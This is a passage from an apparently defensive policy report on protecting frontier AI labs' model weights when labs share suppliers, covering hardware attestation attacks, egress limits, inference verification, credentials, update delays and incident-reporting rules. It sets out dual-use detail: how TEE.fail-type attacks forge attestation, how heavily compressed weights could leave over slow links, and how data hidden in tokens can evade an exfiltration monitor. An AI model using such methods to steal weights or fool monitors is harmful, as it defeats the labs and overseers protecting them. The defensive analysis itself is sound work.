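- run only code that carries an approved signature
- resist or detect physical tampering wherever data is readable

Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because the processor, not the AI chip, controls memory isolation and code checks. Chipmakers also generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Current chips cannot stop someone from leaking data by combining several permitted operations. Firmware that allows operations only in an approved order could prevent this, as could larger blocks of code that the lab has checked as a whole. Labs cannot add most of the missing features later, because the manufacturer has to design them into the silicon. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable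 chips will arrive in time.

Three attacks published in 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, showed why the exclusion of physical attacks matters. In each, researchers placed a small device between a server's memory and its socket and used it to extract secrets that the processor was supposed to protect. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5 and defeats the latest protections from Intel and AMD. TEE.fail also defeats attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, because that attestation depends on the processor.

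Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness. The processors encrypt the same data at the same memory location the same way every time. An earlier Intel design for personal computers avoided this, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai does not think waiting for a hardware fix is realistic as of 2026. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation.

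The attacks are cheap, but the attacker has to open the server and, for TEE.fail, also control its operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). A remote hacker normally cannot do this, but a cloud company's own staff might be able to, and they are among the people confidential computing is meant to keep out.

Extracting the weights from one opened server would harm the lab using it, but forged attestation could affect more than one lab. Sakurai explains that on some Intel systems an attacker can extract the key that signs attestation reports. The attacker could do this on their own server, far from any lab, and then make that server look properly protected. A lab's key server that accepts any genuine chip might send it the decryption key, and the same forgery could work against a second lab. The attacker would still need a way to reach each lab's key server and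 a copy of the encrypted weights.

Sakurai proposes that the organisation running a group of machines sign a certificate for each processor's unique identification number. A key server would then refuse a genuine processor that is not on the organisation's list. In tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The organisation could also remove a compromised machine from the list without waiting for the manufacturer. The scheme does not help if the attacker has access to the organisation's own machines, and someone who stole its signing key could presumably add machines to the list.

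An attacker may not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from Milan, one generation of AMD's server processors. The result covers only that generation, but an attack that needs no physical access is easier to repeat at another data centre.

Despite these weaknesses, confidential computing still stops a neighbouring tenant, a curious administrator or a remote intruder who has taken over the host machine, unless they can mount one of these more advanced attacks. Frontier labs are at an early stage of using it. Gekker and colleagues describe joint projects between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic to bring it to models that serve customers, but they see a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. For example, operators lack tools to monitor a protected system and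 don't know how to investigate an incident inside one. Most of the work also concerns models in use, although labs hold equally sensitive data during training.

A lab that uses several kinds of chip may also find that some do not support confidential computing. Google's TPUs do not yet support it, according to elsiejang1's newsletter *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, which is a weak source for a technical claim about Google. Even if that claim is wrong, uneven support is a weakness, because a thief who can choose between copies of a model will target the one on the least protected chip.

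### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who cannot carry the weights out on a disk has to send them over a network. A lab can slow the transfer by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights.

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could send two terabytes (16 trillion bits) in about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 185 days. The slower rate would give defenders six months to notice a theft that a night shift could miss at the faster rate.

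The thief can shorten this time by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, note that companies already compress models by a factor of two to four for everyday use. A thief can compress much further, because a damaged copy can be repaired later with more training. Brown and colleagues reduced a small open model to about a sixteenth of its size, and after repair its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was 1.6% lower than the original's. The repair used about 1 billion tokens, compared with 7 trillion for the original training.

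Brown and colleagues also calculate the chance that a theft goes undetected, assuming the defender is equally likely to detect it each day. The table applies their method with a hypothetical 1% daily chance of detection.

| Size of the copy | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second | Chance of escaping notice at 1 megabit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 16% |
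| One sixteenth | 17 minutes | 11.6 days | 89% |
| One hundredth | 2.7 minutes | 1.9 days | 98% |

A lab that wants a theft to take six months should therefore base its limit on the smallest useful copy of the model. If that copy is a sixteenth of the full size, the limit has to be about 62 kilobits per second. Nobody has published a test of such strong compression on a frontier model. Brown and colleagues think larger models may compress even further, possibly by a factor of 160 for a model with 70 billion weights. They infer this from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not test a repaired model of that size.

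The SL5 draft makes such a limit its last line of defence. It places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks containing only the machines and software that need direct access to them. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the outgoing flow of data, so the cap holds even if an intruder controls the software and nobody notices the theft. Transfers too large for the cap have to leave on encrypted disks. The draft does not set a number for the cap, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the attacker a lab expects. It assumes that the weights are much larger than the results that need to leave.

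That assumption is easier to meet in a research lab than in a public service, and the draft covers only networks with no outside connections. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, roughly 30 kilobytes. A 1-megabit-per-second link could carry the answers for about 360,000 such users. A service with 100 million users would need nearly 280 megabits per second, enough to send two terabytes in 16 hours.

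A limit can be more effective if the operator of a public service also checks that outgoing text came from the model. This technique, called inference verification, uses a separate server to check a sample of the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that the attacker must not be able to predict which answers the server will check, or stolen data could leave in the others. The checking server also needs its own tight limit.

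*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a version that can raise an alarm after any answer while keeping false alarms rare. Across four models, it quickly caught simulated attackers who did not know the random seed, the number that determines how the server picks each word. Some attackers who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token escaped detection for 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 33 trillion tokens to send a sixteenth of two terabytes, but only about 8,500 to send a 256-bit encryption key.

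Limits on outgoing data therefore protect weights much better than keys, passwords or research secrets. They can also fail when a lab keeps an encrypted backup of the weights somewhere the limit doesn't apply, because a thief who had already copied the backup would need to get out only the key.

A lab also has to cover every route data could take out. IAPS mentions covert channels and the separate networks that administrators use to manage servers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the links between AI chips have no points where a defender could inspect traffic or enforce a rule.

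Limits on outbound data mainly give a second lab time to respond. An intruder who reaches two labs through one supplier may need months to copy out each set of weights, so if one lab notices, the other may still be able to prevent the theft of most of its own. But if the cloud company's control plane sets the limits for both labs, the same intruder could raise both. A limit built into separate hardware at each lab's boundary avoids this.

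### Approval by several people through separate systems

No single account should be able to carry out especially dangerous actions, such as exporting the weights, releasing their decryption key or changing the list of approved software. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve sensitive operations on the most capable models, at least one of them from a small group with the strictest vetting. The lab can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person can decrypt anything alone.

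Requiring two approvals adds little protection if both depend on the same system. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of taking over each approver's account. If the two takeovers are independent, the chance of getting both accounts is 1%. But if both people log in through the same identity provider and the intruder has administrator rights there, the intruder can approve a request as both of them. One approver could instead use a device that the lab manages itself, with a key that the identity provider cannot replace.

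The separate device matters most for the second lab. Without it, an intruder at an identity provider that serves two labs could pass both labs' checks in the same way, rather than having to deceive or corrupt someone at each lab.

Export approval rules don't stop a technician who can read the weights directly from a machine's memory. The SL5 draft therefore applies a similar rule to physical access. At least two authorised people must be present wherever machines can access the protected models, and visitors, including suppliers' staff, need a constant escort. At a data centre that serves several labs, these requirements would reduce the risk to every lab of theft by one corrupt employee.

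The US government standard the draft builds on warns that requiring two approvals can be a problem when someone has to act immediately. It also warns that the two people might collude, and suggests rotating the duty to reduce that risk.

### Narrow, short-lived credentials

A supplier often needs credentials to do its work, so a lab has to assume that an intruder at the supplier will find them. The lab can limit the damage by making each credential work only for one task and a short time.

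If a thief copies a supplier's stored credentials at a random moment and tries them two days later, about 98% of those with a 90-day lifetime will still work, but none with a one-hour lifetime will. If the two AI keys that Wiz traced in autumn 2026 had expired after an hour, they would have worked in the thief's early test but failed days later, when heavy use began.

Short-lived credentials are particularly useful for protecting a second lab, because intruders often work through their victims one at a time. The stolen credentials for the second lab may expire while the intruder is still exploring the first lab's systems. Short lifetimes help less against an intruder who uses automated tools to exploit all the stolen credentials at once, or who stays inside the supplier and collects new credentials as they arrive.

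Narrow access limits what a thief can reach before a stolen credential expires. A supplier should hold a separate key for each lab, and each key should open only the files the supplier needs. Those files also need checking for more powerful credentials, which Cursor's files contained.

Neither measure helps if the attacker controls the system that issues credentials. The group that stole Microsoft's signing key could make new tokens whenever it wanted, so a short expiry time would have hindered it only slightly. As a partial answer, the ETSI specification lists decryption that works only on particular hardware. An attacker with a valid token would then also need to control the right machine.

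### Staged and delayed software updates

A supplier can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages, which CrowdStrike failed to do in 2024. A lab can also protect itself by waiting at least a day before installing any new package version. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes, so a lab with this rule would have avoided them.

Delaying updates by different amounts protects a second lab better than having both labs wait the same time. If one lab installs an update after a day and another after a week, a fault that appears within a few days will affect only the first. If both wait a week, they are safe only if somebody else finds the fault in that time. Waiting works because other users or security researchers find faults first, and it would work less well if everyone waited.

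Delaying an update that repairs a security flaw, such as the one in Nvidia's container software, leaves a lab exposed to that flaw for longer. Labs therefore need a faster process for urgent repairs, but an attacker may try to disguise a malicious update as an urgent repair. Delay also does little against sabotage that stays hidden for months.

The SL5 draft relies more on inspection than on waiting. It adopts a rule that a lab should assess products before accepting or updating them. The lab tests a sample of AI chips to confirm that they block the host from accessing memory and reject unsigned firmware. The lab must also test and sign every program before it can run inside a Weight Enclave. A publisher's signature would not be enough, since TanStack's malicious packages had valid signatures. The lab's signature shows that its own staff or tools have examined the code, though they may still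 have missed something.

The lab cannot replace every signature with its own, because under the draft, AI chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This prevents an intruder who controls the host machine from installing their own firmware on the chip. But an intruder who obtained the manufacturer's signing key could in principle send malicious firmware to any lab that uses the chip. If labs installed firmware at different times, they might detect the malicious version before it reached all of them.

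### When the labs share the defence itself

If every lab adopted the same attestation system, a flaw in that system would become a new common cause of failure. Suppose all five labs used one company's service to check reports from their chips. An attacker who made the service accept a forged report might obtain decryption keys from all five. During an outage of the service, no lab could start a new machine with its weights.

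Labs are under strong pressure to share attestation tools. Gekker and colleagues note that there is no common standard for checking attestations from different manufacturers, and they recommend common formats, checking tools and key management software. Each lab would then have less to build, and more experts would examine the result. Sharing is probably worthwhile for labs that would otherwise have no working attestation, because it lowers every lab's risk, even if it does not lower the chance that a second lab is compromised when the first is.

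How much risk the labs share depends on which part they have in common:

- A common *format* for reports is fairly safe, because each lab can write its own software to read it.
- Common *checking software* would carry the same mistakes to every lab that runs it, though each lab could limit who can reach its copy.
- A common *checking service* adds a single set of staff, servers and keys for an intruder to attack.
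- A common *root of trust* is the hardest to avoid. All five labs use Nvidia's chips, and there is no independent way to confirm Nvidia's signatures.

A lab can reduce its dependence on any one part by requiring two independent checks. For example, its key server could require both the manufacturer's signature and an entry on the lab's own list of machines. Requiring reports from both the processor and the Nvidia chip adds less protection, because TEE.fail showed that one attack could defeat both.

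Thiergart and colleagues apply the principle to links between data centres by requiring two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. If each device had an independent 5% chance of being defeated, the chance of both being defeated would be 0.25%. However, the second device makes the link less available, because the link stops if either device does. The draft leaves open how to provide backups for devices that shut the link when they fail.

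A widely adopted standard could spread a mistake. For example, if labs all set their limits on outgoing data using the same wrong assumption about compression, all of those limits would be too loose. The risk is still small because Thiergart and colleagues describe their draft as preliminary and invite corrections. No lab has announced that it meets the draft.

| Control | Route it cuts | Shared component that remains |
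|---|---|---|
| Encryption keys held by each lab | Theft of stored weights and backups from the cloud company | The rented machines that decrypt the weights; the cloud's key service and identity system, if the lab keeps its key there |
| Confidential computing with attestation | Reading of memory by cloud staff, other tenants or an intruder on the host machine | Chip designs, firmware and the manufacturer's root of trust; any common checking service |
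| Limits on outgoing data | Bulk transfer of weights over the network | The control plane, if it sets the limits; the same model of limiting device |
| Approval by several people through separate systems | Misuse of one stolen account or theft by one corrupt employee | The identity provider, if all the approvers log in through it |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Later use of credentials stolen from a supplier | The system that issues and signs the credentials |
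| Staged or delayed updates | Arrival of the same bad update at every lab at once | The software itself and the publisher's signing key |

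## Incident notice, dependency maps and rules for critical suppliers

A limit on outgoing data gives a second lab time to respond, but only if somebody warns it. A lab that hears about a break-in early enough can cut off the supplier's credentials and connection before the attacker gets in.

Suppose an intruder breaks into a supplier of two labs in 5% of years and immediately gets into one of them. Every day after that, the intruder has a 10% chance of getting into the other, until that lab cuts the supplier off. If it does so after *t* days, then:

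P(second lab falls) = 1 − 0.9ᵗ

The table applies this to delays from earlier cases, counted from the day the supplier noticed the problem.

| Delay | Example | Second lab falls | Both fall in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Hypothetical | 10% | 0.5% |
| 3 days | Fireworks to Uber | 27% | 1.4% |
| 16 days | Mixpanel to OpenAI | 81% | 4.1% |
| 27 days | Fireworks to Notion | 94% | 4.7% |

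If the two labs are equally likely to be hit first, cutting the notice delay from 16 days to one lowers each lab's yearly risk from about 4.5% to 2.8%. The chance that both are compromised drops much more, by almost 90%. Fast notice mainly reduces correlation because it comes too late to protect the first lab.

Sometimes even three days is too slow. The attacker had already read Uber's files when Fireworks's warning arrived.

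### What a useful notice contains

A lab can act on very little information if it knows which access to cancel. The first notice should cover:

- which of the lab's keys, accounts and files the intruder could have reached
- when the intrusion began, and whether it has ended
- traces the lab can look for in its own logs, such as network addresses
- whether the failure began at one of the supplier's own suppliers
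- what the supplier does not yet know, and when it will report again

Notion acted on an incomplete notice when it cut off Fireworks before learning that real records were involved.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires firms to report major ICT incidents in three stages, so they can report an incident before they know its cause. The European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies that coordinate financial regulators, describe these stages in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). A firm sends a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours, and a final one within another month.

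AI companies would first have to agree on what to report. The Foundation for American Innovation found no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or tampering with checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). It recommends a standard list of AI incidents, with a response plan for each.

The notice has to reach every lab whose systems the supplier can still enter, including labs that use the supplier through another company. It should also go to a government body that can look for the same attacker elsewhere. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* argues that informing every regulator involved allows a faster and better coordinated response. But the labs still need their own notice, because a regulator cannot cancel their keys.

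Contracts can delay warnings. A supplier typically promises to tell a customer about breaches of that customer's own data, but this may not cover a weakness the supplier has found at another customer. Confidentiality terms may also stop the supplier from naming the other customer. Delays add up along a chain of suppliers. If three companies each take three days to pass on a warning, the second lab in the example has a 61% chance of being compromised before it can act.

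Liability is another reason to wait, because an early notice may turn out to be wrong and can become evidence in a lawsuit. Suppliers also risk losing customers, as Mixpanel lost OpenAI after its breach and Fireworks lost Cursor. A lab that discovers a problem may see little benefit in helping its rivals. Nor can it count on learning about their problems from the news, since the four labs in the Irregular case took seven weeks to make their incidents public.

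### Registers of shared suppliers

A supplier knows its own customers but may not know who depends on those customers. Suppose one lab checks its employees' logins through company X and another through company Y, and both X and Y run on the same cloud. The two labs' supplier lists would show nothing in common. Someone who had the supplier lists of both labs and of X and Y would see that a failure of the cloud could affect both labs.

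Under the EU's DORA, each financial firm keeps a register of its contracts for technology services. EU regulators collected these registers as the first step in choosing which suppliers to oversee directly, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

A register for AI labs would have to cover more than technology suppliers, because a list of cloud and software companies could miss Mercor or Irregular. European banks faced a similar gap. Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* describes guidelines from September 2026 that extend supplier checks to services outside technology and encourage firms to align the new register with their DORA register or combine the two.

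The US government has struggled to map its own dependencies. After simulating an attack on two agencies, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law recommended that the White House's cyber office have officials look for software monocultures across all departments. The Center also asked NIST, the US standards body, to develop a way to measure them.

An attacker could use a register of this kind to find the one company that secures several labs' logins. The register's keeper can reduce this risk by recording only suppliers' names and the type of access they have, and by storing the full list offline. Replacing the names with codes would give only limited protection, because there are few large identity companies and a thief who knew the coding method could encode each name and look for matches.

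The keeper could also tell each lab only how many others use a supplier, without naming them. With five labs, a lab could sometimes work out from the number which others they are, but this would still reveal much less than sharing the whole register. A lab needs only the number to know that it should prepare for a shared failure.

### What financial regulators can compel

DORA also brings the most important technology suppliers under direct EU oversight. In November 2025, the three European Supervisory Authorities named 19 critical providers. They include Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, and all four also supply frontier labs. Each provider has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers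 under DORA?*

Under DORA, the lead overseer can demand documents, inspect the provider and fine it daily if it refuses to cooperate. The overseer's security recommendations are not binding, but national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using a provider. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that control over the cloud companies could be limited, although the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

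The UK's regime gives regulators more direct authority. The Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties". The Bank of England and two other financial regulators can then set and enforce rules for them, collect information and investigate (HM Treasury, 2024). The first four suppliers, again Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, came under the regime on July 13, 2026. A second group brought the total to nine on November 17, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

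These suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to regulators, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that they must communicate promptly with the firms that rely on them, particularly during major incidents. AI labs would benefit most from this last duty, because warnings would go directly to the companies that can act on them.

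The UK rules cover only the services that these suppliers provide to the financial sector, so they would not apply to data centres that served only AI labs. Labs may still benefit, since a cloud company that improves its identity system to satisfy a bank regulator will probably improve it for every customer.

There is little evidence yet of what either regime has achieved. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025. Almost a third of these began with a failure at another company, and about 10% were cybersecurity incidents. The reports reveal common causes that a single firm might mistake for a local problem. The European Supervisory Authorities link a jump in reported incidents in February to an outage of TARGET2, a European payment system, and one in April to the power cut in Spain and Portugal. They warn that one failure at a shared supplier can generate dozens of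 reports, because each affected firm files its own.

The authorities found that two thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption to customers and transactions, and they suggest that quick detection and response often helped. That may be right, but they had no comparable figures from before DORA. Katten's *ESAs publish first report on major ICT-related incidents under DORA* treats the report as a baseline for measuring later trends. The count leaves out about 15% of the incidents because their final reports had not arrived in time.

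The figures show little about the oversight of critical providers, because the authorities named those providers only six weeks before the end of 2025. The UK regime is even newer, so for now the case for both rests mainly on their design.

### Rules for AI labs and their data centres

No comparable regime covers the companies that supply AI labs. NIST published a draft on data-centre security, SP 800-239, in July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes a "trust dilemma" in data centres with several tenants. Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator must defend itself against malicious code and hostile tenants.

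Guo and Tomlinson recommend checking every user and device continuously, using confidential computing and having a person approve critical actions. They also suggest that some high-security sites could limit the rate of outgoing data, a measure the SL5 draft requires. They list supply chain attacks as a threat but leave the security of suppliers and staff to a separate project. They do not discuss a duty to warn other labs, or what happens when several labs depend on one supplier.

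The draft is voluntary, and no final version appears to have been published since comments closed on September 25. It could still become binding in practice. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that earlier NIST guidance became a requirement for federal contractors. The firm also notes that the draft emphasises data-centre operators' obligations more than those of tenants or model owners.

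The European specification ETSI TS 104 033 also concerns the platform. According to Help Net Security, it requires separate keys for each tenant and logs that nobody can secretly alter. It also supports a "bill of materials", a verifiable record of how a lab built and trained a model. After a breach, the logs could help a lab check the supplier's account of what the intruder did, and the bill of materials could help investigators trace tampering. These records would make an incident notice more useful, but they don't ensure that a lab receives one.

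Three other sets of rules apply to the labs themselves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it are expected to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights, within five days. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours.

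| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Who receives notice, and when | Suppliers shared between labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-239 | Voluntary draft | No duty to notify | Risks between tenants only |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Published specification | No known duty to warn other labs | Separation of tenants only |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in 2025 | EU AI Office, within five days for stolen weights | Not addressed |
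| California's SB 53 | In force | State government, within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Not addressed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | State government, within 72 hours | Not addressed |

California's law has a large gap on theft. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a lab would not have to report that a spy agency had quietly copied its model.

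None of the five rules requires a lab or its supplier to warn another lab. Even if a government passed on each report immediately, the deadlines would often be too long. In the earlier example, the second lab has a 41% chance of being compromised within five days and a 79% chance within 15. A rule aimed at shared suppliers would have to put the first reporting duty on the supplier, as the UK's financial rules do, and set a deadline closer to DORA's 24 hours.

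### Cost, secrecy and antitrust

Reporting takes staff away from fixing the problem, and a false alarm can be expensive because a lab that cuts off a cloud company may have to stop a training run on thousands of chips. Labs can limit this cost by agreeing in advance on smaller steps, such as replacing keys first and disconnecting only if they find signs of an intruder. The paperwork should be far lighter than in finance. The EU's figures imply that DORA covers roughly 19,000 firms, while a register for frontier labs would begin with about five. Under certain conditions, DORA also lets a supplier file one report for all the firms an incident affects, and AI rules could do the same.

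Labs also have reasons to keep supplier contracts and security warnings secret. A rival might infer from a new contract what a lab plans to build, and an attacker who learns of a warning may act sooner or cover their tracks. Sending notices privately to a few security staff reduces both risks, and the notices need not describe a lab's projects. Secrecy is a stronger objection to a shared register of suppliers than to incident notice, because the register has to exist before anything goes wrong. If labs refused to share a register, each could still require its suppliers to name their own suppliers and to pass on any warnings from those companies within a day.

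The antitrust concern is that competitors who discuss their suppliers might also coordinate prices or agree to drop the same company. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement covers a warning about a stolen key much more clearly than a joint list of supplier contracts. An independent body could hold the list, leave out prices and let each lab decide for itself whether to change suppliers.
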